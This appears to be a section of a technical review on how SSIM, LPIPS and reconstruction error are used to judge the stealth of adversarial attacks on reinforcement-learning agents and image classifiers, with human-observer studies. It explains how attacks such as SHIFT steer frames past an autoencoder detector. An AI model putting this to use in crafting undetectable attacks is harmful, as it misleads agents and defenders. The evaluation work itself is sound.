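Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that simple formulas such as SSIM miss much of what people perceive. Their alternative, LPIPS, compares two images by the responses they produce in a neural network trained to classify photographs. Each layer of the network has many channels, each of which maps how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to larger and more complex ones.

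The calculation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the channels of several layers. AlexNet, an early and fairly small classifier, supplies five layers with 1,152 channels in total.
2. At each position in each layer, treat the channel values as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vectors from the other's, and multiply the difference in each channel by a learned weight.
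4. Square the results and add them up across the channels.
5. Average these sums over all positions in a layer, then add the averages from all the layers.

In symbols, the distance between images x and x₀ is:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

Here ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the scaled vectors at one position in layer l, wₗ holds the weights for the layer's channels, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The inner sum runs over all positions in the layer, which is Hₗ positions high and Wₗ wide. Identical images have a distance of 0.

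Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position their values are 3 and 4 for the clean image and 4 and 3 for the altered one. Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Averaged over a layer of 10 by 10 positions, this adds 0.0008 to the distance. If the altered values had been 6 and 8, the position would have added nothing, because scaling removes any change that keeps the channels in the same proportion.

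LPIPS also averages over positions, so it dilutes a small change as SSIM does, but the dilution is harder to calculate. Each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so a missing ball can affect a considerable share of the positions there. The size of the effect depends on which patterns the network has learned and how heavily LPIPS weights them. The size of the ball alone therefore doesn't give a general bound like the 0.97 for SSIM.

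### Training on human choices

Zhang and colleagues took the channel weights from an experiment with people. In each trial, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a colour photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds on average. The collection holds about 484,000 choices. The training data has about 151,000 sets of three patches with two choices per set, and the test data has five choices per set.

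The distortions included noise, blur, compression, changes in colour and small shifts in position. Others came from neural networks used to remove noise, add colour or sharpen a picture. None of the distortions Zhang and colleagues list removes an object and fills in the background.

In the standard version of LPIPS, training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the weights on its channels. A small additional network receives the distances from the original to the two distorted patches and predicts which patch people chose, and the weights are adjusted to improve these predictions. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, since a larger difference in a channel should not make two images count as more alike. Many weights ended at exactly zero, including 80 per cent of those in AlexNet's first layer and 28 per cent in its fifth. Differences in those channels add nothing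 to the distance at that layer.

Across six test sets, a typical person would agree with the recorded human choices 73.9 per cent of the time, because people often disagree with one another. SSIM agreed with them 63.1 per cent of the time, the l2 distance 63.2 per cent and LPIPS with AlexNet 69.8 per cent, so LPIPS closes about three-fifths of the gap between SSIM and a person. Two of the test sets contain the kinds of distortion used in training, which favours LPIPS. On the other four, which contain the output of real image-processing software, LPIPS agreed 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 per cent for SSIM and 69.5 per cent for a person.

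These choices show which of two changes looks larger, but not how large a change must be before anyone notices it, so an LPIPS distance of 0.02 does not by itself mean that a change is invisible. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this with another test, in which people saw the original and a distorted patch for one second each and said whether they were the same. Measures that predicted the choices well also tended to predict which distorted patches people would mistake for the original, with a correlation of 0.93 between the measures' scores on the two tests. Later work found that LPIPS agrees well with people's judgments of adversarial images, although *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* shows that imperceptible changes can reverse its rankings.

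Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to reduce the influence of meaning on people's similarity judgments. A small piece of a photograph encourages people to compare texture and sharpness instead of subject matter. That is sensible for comparing two compression methods, but a missing pedestrian is serious almost entirely because of what it means. The LPIPS weights come from choices in which the experimenters minimized the role of meaning as far as they could.

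### From colour photographs to game frames

LPIPS values depend on the backbone, the network that supplies the features. The official software, described on PyPI's page *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, offers AlexNet (the default), VGG and SqueezeNet. All three match human judgments about equally often, 69 to 70 per cent of the time. But each has its own layers, channels and weights, so a distance of 0.02 with one backbone need not correspond to 0.02 with another.

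The page also includes a request for researchers to state which version of LPIPS they used. The documentation for IQA-PyTorch, another package that includes LPIPS, lists a normalisation bug in version 0.0, since replaced by version 0.1. A paper that reports only "LPIPS" omits details readers need to compare its scores with those in other papers.

The LPIPS distance also depends on the size of the image. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of deleting a ball from an 84-by-84 frame, then repeats the measurement on a frame twice as wide and twice as high, with a ball of the same size in pixels. Each layer now has about four times as many positions, but the ball affects roughly as many as before, so the distance falls to about a quarter. If the original frame were enlarged instead, the ball would grow with it, and the distance would not fall in this way. It could still change, because the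 network's filters have a fixed size in pixels and would respond to smoother edges and larger shapes. Zhang and colleagues scored one collection of photographs at five sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 128 to 512 pixels.

The official LPIPS software expects colour images with values from −1 to 1, whereas Sun and colleagues' agents work from greyscale frames. Copying a greyscale frame into all three colour channels makes it a valid input, but not a typical one for a network trained on colour photographs. The scale is also easy to get wrong. According to TorchMetrics' *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity*, that package assumes values from −1 to 1 by default. If a user passes it a frame with values from 0 to 1 without changing the default, the network receives a pale image with half the contrast.

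Even with the correct settings, LPIPS may not agree with people on small game frames as well as it does on photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested it on photographs and video, so their results cannot settle this. Some of those results are encouraging, though. Networks trained on tasks quite different from classification, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, agreed with people about as well as classifiers did. LPIPS also still agreed with people better than SSIM did on the output of software that had played no part in its training.

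Other results give less reason to trust LPIPS on game frames. A network with random weights agreed with people only 64.3 per cent of the time, barely more often than the l2 distance. Most of the advantage of LPIPS therefore comes from what its network learned from photographs, and a game frame with large flat areas, hard edges and objects a few pixels wide is very different from a photograph. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of AlexNet on human choices, instead of the channel weights alone, agreement rose from 78.7 to 80.6 per cent on the kinds of distortion used in training but fell from 65.3 to 64.3 per cent on the output of real software. Since an improvement on one kind of damage to photographs may not carry over to another, good performance on game frames needs its own evidence. A direct test would repeat the experiment with game frames and include missing objects among the changes.

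### Plausibility, history and importance

SSIM and LPIPS only compare two images, so neither measures whether the altered frame is plausible in itself. Both are also symmetric, so adding a ball to an empty frame gives the same score as deleting it. If an attacker drew a second ball on a plain part of a Pong frame, SSIM would still be about 0.97, even though the game never shows two balls. A genuine frame from a second later, with the ball and both bats in new positions, would probably score lower.

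Frame-by-frame scores can improve when a sequence becomes less believable. If an attacker deletes the ball from every frame, the mean SSIM is about 0.97. If the attacker deletes it from every other frame, the mean rises to between 0.98 and 0.99 because the untouched frames score 1. However, the ball now flickers, which anyone watching the game would notice at once.

The formulas also contain nothing about the agent or its task. On a plain background, deleting the ball produces the same SSIM as deleting a decorative speck of the same size and brightness. Wang and colleagues suggested that some applications could give more weight to regions of interest, though they weighted all regions equally. An evaluator could give extra weight to the area around the ball, but would need to know in advance which objects matter, and that can change from one moment to the next. A ball about to reach the agent's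 bat matters more to the agent's next move than one travelling away. Sun and colleagues measure the effect on decisions separately, by recording the agent's total reward and how often the altered frame changes its action.

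## Measurements reported in attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who propose a new attack on an agent usually report similarity scores for the false frames as well as the reward the agent lost. Sun and colleagues' paper on SHIFT, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, reports reconstruction error, SSIM and LPIPS for thirteen attack settings in the same game. The scores often disagree, and SHIFT is designed to lower the score used to measure realism.

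### Definitions and their substitutes

Write S* for Sun and colleagues' set of valid frames, those the environment can reach, and Proj(s) for the member of S* nearest to a frame s. The frame is realistic if

‖Proj(s) − s‖₂ ≤ δ₁

for some threshold δ₁. A clean frame is its own nearest valid frame, so its distance is exactly zero.

The last k observations are faithful if the distances ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖₂ sum to at most a second threshold, δ₂, where sᵢ is the true frame at step i and oᵢ is the valid frame nearest to the observed one. The experiments use a history of four frames. A frame is consistent with that history if its nearest valid frame has a nonzero probability of coming next.

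The paper gives neither threshold a value, so the experiments never classify a frame as realistic or unrealistic. They report scores that stand in for the definitions:

| Property | What the definition requires | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A small distance to the nearest valid frame | Reconstruction error |
| History consistency | A possible next frame, given those already observed | Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive frames |
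| Faithfulness | A small total distance to the true frames | SSIM and LPIPS against the true frame |

The substitute for history consistency captures the least of the definition it replaces. History consistency depends on which frames can follow which, but the Wasserstein distance measures only how far brightness moves between two frames. A frozen game would therefore score a perfect zero, and a recording played backwards would score the same as one played forwards, even though the cars would be driving in reverse.

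### Scores in Freeway

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT in four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and a driving simulator. They tabulate the realism and similarity scores only for Freeway, an Atari game where the player crosses a busy road. Freeway's background doesn't change, so convincing frames are probably easier to generate for it than for the driving simulator.

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over several steps. The model learns from clean play to generate the next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT steers each image towards content that makes the agent choose a worse action. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, while SHIFT-I uses the frames the agent has already observed, so each false frame follows from the earlier ones. In the Freeway examples, SHIFT-O adds a fake car to slow the agent down, and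 SHIFT-I leads the agent to step in front of a real one.

The table below gives the scores for nine of the thirteen settings. PGD and PA-AD are two methods of computing noise that misleads an agent. The defence, DP-DQN, uses a diffusion model to clean up the agent's observations. A lower number is better for the attacker in every column except SSIM.

| Attack | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein (×10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS | Reward |
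|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise, 1/255 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 30.0 |
| PGD noise, 15/255 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 | 29.0 |
| PA-AD noise, 15/255 | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.589 | 0.237 | 29.0 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 | 27.2 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 9.32 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.074 | 26.8 |
| Brightness and contrast | 15.30 | 0.80 | 0.943 | 0.046 | – |
| Blur | 5.81 | 0.82 | 0.597 | 0.354 | – |
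| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 | 10.6 |

The scores for blur and for brightness and contrast come from a single randomly chosen episode, and the paper does not report DP-DQN's reward under either attack.

The clearest result is for SHIFT-O. By SSIM and LPIPS, its frames are at least as close to the true ones as frames with 1/255 noise, but they reduce the reward to 21.8, compared with 30.0 for the noise. An undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. SHIFT uses neither SSIM nor LPIPS to generate its frames, so it has not optimised them directly. The scores are therefore good evidence that a very small change can do much more harm when it alters what the picture shows.

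SHIFT-I does the most damage, changing the agent's action in 51 per cent of steps. Sun and colleagues warn that its invented trajectories can depart significantly from the true ones, yet its mean SSIM is 0.99. Moving a single Pong ball across a plain background would lower SSIM about six times as much as SHIFT-I does, so most of each false frame must match the true one. The model can probably predict the traffic well from earlier frames, so little would differ apart from the player and perhaps a car or two.

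### Where the scores disagree

The SSIM and reconstruction error rankings differ most for the change in brightness and contrast. Only SHIFT and the 1/255 noise have a better SSIM, but this change has the worst reconstruction error in the table, at 15.3.

The formulas can account for both numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 15.3 over 84 by 84 pixels is a root-mean-square error of 15.3 / 84 = 0.18 per pixel, or about 46 brightness levels out of 255. An autoencoder trained only on the game's normal colours could produce such an error by returning the frame at its usual brightness. SSIM is much less sensitive to such a change. If a flat area brightens from 0.40 to 0.58, SSIM's brightness term is (2 × 0.40 × 0.58) / (0.40² + 0.58²), or about 0.93, and the other two terms stay at 1.

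Both scores are reasonable given what each one measures. Freeway doesn't normally change its colours in this way, so the altered frame is far from anything the game would produce, even though every car is in the right place. The same change might be ordinary for a street camera, whose exposure varies with the weather.

Blurring the frame and shifting it by one pixel give almost the same SSIM. LPIPS is nearly five times as large for the blur, while reconstruction error is about 60 per cent larger for the shift. A researcher could therefore describe the blurred frame as about as faithful as the shifted one, much less faithful, or more faithful, depending on the score they chose.

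Reconstruction error can also conflict with what people see. PGD noise of 15/255 has a lower error than a one-degree rotation, which moves the corners of the frame by only about one pixel, but a person would be more likely to notice the noise. Sun and colleagues call noise of that size easily recognisable in their driving frames and accept that small image transformations can be imperceptible. The rotated frame is unrealistic by their definition because the road in Freeway is always straight, and even a slight tilt changes many pixels along the edges of the lanes.

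The Wasserstein distance hardly separates the attacks. Seven of the nine values lie between 0.80 and 0.89, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 wherever the table gives more than one episode. The difference between SHIFT-I's 0.84 and SHIFT-O's 0.89 is well within the spread of either, though Sun and colleagues interpret it as better temporal consistency for SHIFT-I. The paper also describes the measurement as comparing each false frame with the previous false frame in the main text, but with the previous true frame in an appendix caption. The SHIFT values are identical in both places, although the two calculations should give different results for an invented trajectory.

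### Steering towards a low reconstruction error

SHIFT's low reconstruction error need not mean that its frames are realistic, because the attack minimises that error directly. Pushing an image towards a bad decision can make it look wrong, so SHIFT corrects it with an autoencoder after each generation step:

s ← s − ∇‖s − AE(s)‖₂

Subtracting the error's gradient ∇ changes the frame in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For an ideal autoencoder, which returns the nearest image in its range, the gradient has length 1, so one correction would move the frame one unit towards its reconstruction and reduce the error by one. SHIFT generates a frame in five steps and makes a correction after each. The next step may undo part of a correction, but no step follows the last correction.

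Sun and colleagues describe only one autoencoder. It guides the generation of the frames, and they also name their "realism autoencoder detector" as the source of the reported errors. The autoencoder did not guide the noise attacks, rotations or shifts, so SHIFT has an advantage in reconstruction error that may be unrelated to how its frames look.

In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect, the reconstruction error was significantly higher without the correction. Sun and colleagues conclude that the correction makes the frames stealthier and less likely to trigger detection. However, minimising a score lowers it whether or not the score tracks realism. Bouman and Heskes' malformed digits had reconstruction errors close to zero, so a low error does not establish that an image looks realistic.

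In another ablation, Sun and colleagues pushed the agent harder towards bad decisions. It changed its action more often, and the reconstruction error rose. The score therefore still reflects some of the distortion caused by the attack, despite the correction. This makes it useful for tuning SHIFT, but it doesn't show that a frame with an error of 1 is more realistic than a rotated frame with an error of 6.

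A fairer comparison would use a different autoencoder, with its own architecture and training frames, to score all the attacks. Researchers could also record a large library of clean frames and find the one nearest to each false frame. The distance between the two frames would be an upper limit on the false frame's distance to S*, since every frame in the library is valid.

Sun and colleagues report one measurement of this kind, using the true frame as the valid one. Generated frames were closer to the true ones than frames with PGD noise were, even at small budgets. This is better evidence of realism than the reconstruction error because it doesn't depend on an autoencoder. But they discuss the result before adding the push towards bad decisions, and don't make clear whether the measured frames included it. If they didn't, the result would show only that the diffusion model predicts Freeway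 well.

### The missing score for clean frames

SHIFT's tables do not give the reconstruction error of clean frames, so readers have to estimate a normal value from the errors under small-budget noise. PGD, PA-AD and MinBest compute their noise differently, but at a budget of 1/255 their errors are nearly the same, at 3.45, 3.47 and 3.45.

Noise at that budget barely changes the frame. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it moves a frame at most 84 × 1/255 = 0.33 from the clean one. If it moves the autoencoder's reconstruction no further than it moves the frame, the reconstruction error changes by at most 0.66. Clean frames would then have errors between about 2.8 and 4.1, probably close to 3.45.

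The scores for large-budget noise fit this estimate. At a budget of 15/255, noise can have a length of up to 4.94. If the autoencoder reproduced none of it, the noise would combine with the existing error of 3.45 to give √(3.45² + 4.94²) ≈ 6.0. PA-AD scores 6.06, and a variant of it scores 6.01. If clean frames scored 1.0, the total would be only 5.0. PGD and MinBest score lower, at 4.36 and 5.35, perhaps because they didn't use the full budget on every pixel.

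The estimate assumes a pixel scale, which the paper doesn't state, but a scale from −1 to 1 would only widen the range for clean frames to about 2.1 to 4.8. It also assumes that the same autoencoder scored every attack, with the same preprocessing, and that the episodes are comparable. That is plausible in a game with a fixed background, although each attack changes where the player goes. Finally, it assumes that the noise didn't disrupt the autoencoder by accident. There is no particular reason to expect that it did, since the noise targeted the agent.

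If the estimate is right, SHIFT's frames have less than a third of the error of real ones, which is hard to reconcile with SHIFT-O's SSIM of 0.999. For the error to fall from 3.45 to 1.02, the frame and its copy must together move by at least 2.43. If the copy moves no further than the frame, the frame must be at least 1.2 from the clean one, nearly four times as far as 1/255 noise can move it. Yet SHIFT-O has a higher SSIM than that noise does. For changes of the same kind in the same places, the loss of SSIM grows roughly with the square of the change. On that basis, SHIFT-O's frames would be only about 0.2 from the clean ones.

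The changes may lie mostly in high-contrast areas, such as the edges of cars, where a given error lowers SSIM less. Autoencoders often reproduce such details badly, so the corrections could well be concentrated there. Or small changes to the frame may cause large changes in the autoencoder's copy, in which case SHIFT exploits a weakness in the autoencoder. The experiments may also have scaled or prepared the images differently. The published averages are consistent with all of these explanations.

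SHIFT's frames cannot be more realistic than real ones, because every clean frame has a distance of zero from S*, the minimum possible. An error of 3.45 on a clean frame would measure only how badly the autoencoder copies genuine images. SHIFT could reduce this error by replacing details the autoencoder cannot reproduce with ones it can, which might move the frame further from anything the game would draw.

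An unusually low error could reveal the attack. The gap between 3.45 and 1.02 is about eight times the standard deviation in the table for frames with 1/255 noise. A defender who knew the normal range could flag errors below it as well as above it. DIRE, a detector of AI-generated images that Sun and colleagues also tried against SHIFT, flags images with low error, although it reconstructs them with a diffusion model.

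### Rotations that nobody is supposed to notice

Earlier work on agents used only LPIPS to support claims about appearance. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argued that agents also fail under simple changes that require no knowledge of the agent. She tested six of them in five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, a change of perspective and compression artefacts. For comparison, she ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's decision.

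In Pong, a three-degree rotation had an LPIPS distance of 0.10 and a blur had 0.04, compared with 0.61 for Carlini-Wagner. All three made the agent lose almost every point. Across the five games, the simple changes had a lower LPIPS distance than Carlini-Wagner in 27 of 30 cases. The exceptions were blur in two games and compression artefacts in one. These results support Korkmaz's criticism of pixel norms, since Carlini-Wagner is designed to minimise the pixel norm of the change but usually had a higher LPIPS distance than a rotation or a blur.

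She also calls the simple changes "visually imperceptible", but the scores cannot establish that. Her formal definition requires the LPIPS distance to stay below a bound ε, but the paper gives no value of ε below which people stop noticing a change, and it reports no test with viewers. The shift she used in Pong has an LPIPS distance of 0.25, while PGD noise of 15/255 in Sun and colleagues' Freeway results has a distance of only 0.17. The games and settings differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that researchers are far from a shared threshold for "imperceptible".

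Sun and colleagues object that the claim holds only for small transformations. They say people can easily detect the three-degree rotation and the larger shift in Pong, and they print the frames as evidence. A three-degree rotation moves the corners of an 84-pixel frame by about three pixels. A viewer could probably notice it even without seeing the clean frame, since Pong's borders are normally horizontal. Sun and colleagues ran no experiment with viewers either, so both sides rely on their own judgment of the same kind of picture.

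Sun and colleagues also object that LPIPS ignores the order of frames. This is correct, but SHIFT does no better on their own measure of history consistency. The rotated and shifted frames have slightly lower Wasserstein distances than SHIFT's, and Sun and colleagues concede that the two are on the same level. A constant tilt preserves the motion between frames, so a rotated game can stay consistent over time even though every frame looks wrong.

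Their strongest evidence against these transformations is about the effect on the agent's score rather than how realistic the frames look. After they trained a diffusion-based defence on rotated and shifted frames, the agent scored 20 points in Pong under the three-degree rotation and 18.8 under the larger shift, out of a possible 21. Straightening the frame recovers the information the agent uses because the ball and bats keep their relative positions, but when SHIFT moves the ball, the defence has no tilt to correct.

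### Perceptual distance as part of an attack

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3 under a pixel budget. DreamerV3 is an agent that combines past frames into a running internal summary and chooses its actions from that summary. The attack, also called CIVA, restricts its noise to a small set of patterns that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, and it gradually changes the mix of patterns from frame to frame. The researchers compare it with five other attacks, all with a budget of 24/255.

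They describe this budget as a good compromise between attack strength and visual stealth, even though Sun and colleagues found 15/255 easy to see. At this budget, SSIM in Pong ranges from 0.34 to 0.86 across the six attacks, and CIVA has the second-lowest value, 0.57. In Crafter, a survival game, CIVA has the highest, 0.97. The paper's general claim of favourable perceptual similarity therefore depends heavily on the game.

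Wang, Zhu and colleagues also measure how much the noise changes between frames. One rival attack adds the same pattern to every frame, so it gets a perfect score of zero in all three environments, yet it has the lowest SSIM in Pong. The between-frame score doesn't measure how visible the noise is in each frame, so constant noise can score perfectly and still be obvious.

Perceptual distance also enters the attack itself in their version of Illusory, the method of Franzmeyer and colleagues. Sun and colleagues say that the original, which must keep the observations statistically normal, does not scale to images. The CIVA version replaces that requirement with a penalty, so the attacker tries to minimise

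value of the agent's action + λ × D(altered frame, predicted frame)

where D is a perceptual distance, with LPIPS and the l2 distance given as examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the value, but this appears to be a slip, since minimising it would help the agent.) The predicted frame is what a learned model of the environment might expect to come next. LPIPS would therefore help to measure history consistency here, whereas Sun and colleagues use it for faithfulness.

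The penalty did not produce a high SSIM. Illusory scored 0.45 in a walking simulation, 0.60 in Pong and 0.50 in Crafter, while MAD, an attack with no perceptual penalty, scored 0.75, 0.86 and 0.87. The weight λ may have been too small, or the predicted frames may have differed from the true frames used to compute SSIM. The paper gives neither the value of λ nor the distance it used, so the result is weak evidence on whether optimising LPIPS makes an attack harder to see.

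Tables like these are most useful for comparing attacks that one team has run on the same agent with the same code. They can show that one attack does more harm than another at a similar SSIM, as SHIFT-O does in Freeway. But the team proposing a new attack also chooses the settings for the other attacks, and tuning those poorly makes the new one look better.

Comparisons between papers are much weaker. PA-AD has an SSIM of 0.59 at a budget of 15/255 in Sun and colleagues' results and 0.70 at the larger budget of 24/255 in the CIVA results. Sun and colleagues used greyscale Freeway frames of 84 by 84 pixels and do not state their SSIM settings, while the CIVA experiments used colour Pong frames of 64 by 64 pixels and averaged SSIM over the three colour channels. The higher SSIM therefore doesn't show that more noise made the attack less visible.

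## Experiments with human observers

Korkmaz disagrees with Sun and colleagues about whether people would notice a three-degree rotation in Pong, but neither paper tested any viewers. Other researchers have run such tests on photographs. Whether SSIM and LPIPS track what people notice depends heavily on what the researchers asked the viewers to do.

### Comparing two images or judging one

In a comparison test, viewers see a clean image and an altered version of it. They either pick the altered one, which guessing gets right half the time, or say whether the two are the same. In a single-image test, viewers see one image at a time and judge whether it is clean or altered.

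A same-or-different test comes closest to testing faithfulness, because any visible difference counts, however natural the altered image looks. A single-image test comes closest to testing realism. A test that shows viewers both images and asks which was altered falls between the two. For example, if an attacker has cleanly removed a pedestrian, viewers may see immediately that only one frame contains him but still have to guess which frame is genuine.

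Neither design tests history consistency when the images are still, and neither shows whether a detector would raise an alarm. In both, researchers also tell viewers to look for alterations and often train them first, whereas a driver glancing at a screen has had no such preparation. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people saw examples of strong and barely visible noise before judging 50 photographs one by one.

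### Small changes beside the original

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used the same-or-different design to check whether LPIPS could define which attacks are imperceptible. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and an adversarial version of it for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair.

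The researchers tested seven attacks at three strengths each. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for the most damaging change within a limit on LPIPS. The table gives the percentage of pairs that people called different:

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 2, 4 or 8 levels per pixel | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| Noise limited by l2 distance | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6 | 16 | 51 |
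| Slight warping | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| Recolouring | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| PPGD | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPA | 14 | 27 | 45 |

People also called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different, so the weakest attacks were close to invisible under these conditions. The paper describes LPA as imperceptible too, but at medium strength people noticed it more than six times as often as they called identical pairs different.

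For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the percentage of pairs that observers called different. With AlexNet as the backbone, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The paper charts the correlations for SSIM and the l2 distance but doesn't give their values. LPIPS did better than the l2 distance even when its network was untrained. One reason is that attacks of similar visibility had very different pixel distances but similar LPIPS distances.

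Unlike standard LPIPS, this version leaves out the channel weights learned from human choices and takes the square root of the summed differences, so a distance of 0.5 here would be 0.25 without the root. A threshold from this experiment therefore cannot be applied directly to LPIPS values computed with the official software.

The correlation also describes attacks rather than individual images, because averaging removes the differences between pictures, such as whether the noise fell on a clear sky or on leaves. A score that gave every pair the percentage in the table for its attack and strength, regardless of the picture, would have a correlation of 1 with the 21 percentages. Its correlation with people's individual answers would be only about 0.44, assuming equal numbers of answers in each cell, and it could not distinguish between two pictures with the same attack and strength.

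A correlation across attacks supports using a metric to compare how visible several attacks on photographs are on average. It gives much less support to the claim that a particular frame with a low LPIPS distance will go unnoticed. An attacker who sends thousands of frames may be caught because of the few that look worst.

### Large changes judged without the original

Attacks that recolour or regenerate a picture can make large pixel changes while aiming for a natural-looking result. To test whether they succeed, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used *SCOOTER*, a procedure with accompanying software for measuring how real such images look to people.

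The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked for fluent English speakers who were not colour-blind. Recruits then took a five-image colour-vision test, and one mistake disqualified them. Next they read about common kinds of editing and had to find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The first experiment invited 128 people. Of these, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed later attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

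Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images were attention checks. The software chose the photographs at random from a set of 2,966 and didn't deliberately show the original and altered versions of a photograph together. Across six attacks, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. Fazlija and colleagues later added a seventh attack with 50 more participants.

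Showing that two groups of images look equally real requires an equivalence test, since an ordinary test can miss a difference when it has too few participants. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin, and the data must rule that out in both directions. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points after repeatedly drawing random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments. In one experiment, the average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 between groups. The margin therefore reflects ordinary variation between groups of viewers and is little guide to how suspicious an image must look before anyone acts on it.

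All seven attacks failed the test:

| Attack | How it alters the photograph | Success against classifier | Real photographs | Altered photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects and background | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
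| DiffAttack | Edits a diffusion model's code for the image | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Samples similar images from a diffusion model | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Regenerates the image with a diffusion model | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Makes the smallest change that fools several other classifiers | 4% | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 |

Even the smallest gap is five times the margin. The paper concludes that people can easily tell the altered photographs from authentic ones. This is fair for the recolouring attacks but too strong for AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA, whose altered photographs participants rated, on average, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". Participants in those experiments also trusted the real photographs less, so the rating of a real photograph depends partly on which fakes appear alongside it.

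Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist noise of up to 4/255, so the attacks had to make larger changes to fool it, which may have made the images look less realistic. The same methods might fool an undefended classifier or game-playing agent with subtler changes.

### Automatic scores and individual ratings

Fazlija and colleagues compared their human ratings with fifteen full-reference scores, including SSIM and LPIPS. They made the comparison image by image within each attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not do. The correlations below are rank correlations, so a positive value means that the score tended to agree with people about which images looked more real. The number of ratings per image is the total number of ratings divided by the number of altered images rated.

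| Attack | Ratings per altered image | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) | 0.07 (SSIM) |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.17 (PieAPP) | −0.09 (VIF) |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.15 (PSNR) | 0.03 (WaDIQaM) |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) | 0.01 (CW-SSIM) |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) | −0.16 (CW-SSIM) |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) | 0.04 (CW-SSIM) |

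The correlations for SSIM and LPIPS can be no higher than the highest in each row, which is below 0.3 for five of the six attacks. SSIM did worst of all on SemanticAdv, possibly because the attack mainly changes colour, while SSIM was designed to compare patterns of brightness. TOPIQ, a newer score based on a neural network, did best overall, but its correlation was slightly negative for cAdv. PSNR, which is the mean squared error on another scale, did best on Natural Color Fool.

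Some of these correlations would be low even for an excellent score, because an average of two people's opinions is a poor measure of how real an image looks. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), the original proposal for SCOOTER, proposed recruiting 690 people per attack and collecting at least ten ratings for every image, on a slider from −100 to +100. The final study used a five-point scale and as few as 50 people per attack, which is enough to estimate an attack's average rating but left some images with only one or two ratings. However, AdvPP's altered images had about ten ratings each, and no score's correlation with those ratings exceeded 0.10.

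The study also included scores that compare whole collections of images. Natural Color Fool's images were closest to real photographs on the best known of these, the Fréchet distance, although people found them the least convincing. Collection size may explain part of this, because estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be higher for small collections. There were about 2,700 altered images from Natural Color Fool and 241 from AdvPP, which had the worst score.

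GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, rated 89 to 95 per cent of the successful recolouring attacks negatively, but only 29 per cent of AdvPP's images. It could be a cheap first check to reject obvious failures, but an image that passes might still look wrong to people.

### Reconciling the two results

The gap between a correlation of 0.94 in one experiment and ceilings mostly below 0.3 in the other is partly due to their designs. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over many pictures and included attacks of very different strengths. The other experiment ranked pictures within one attack, which is harder because most of them have been altered in the same way and to a similar degree.

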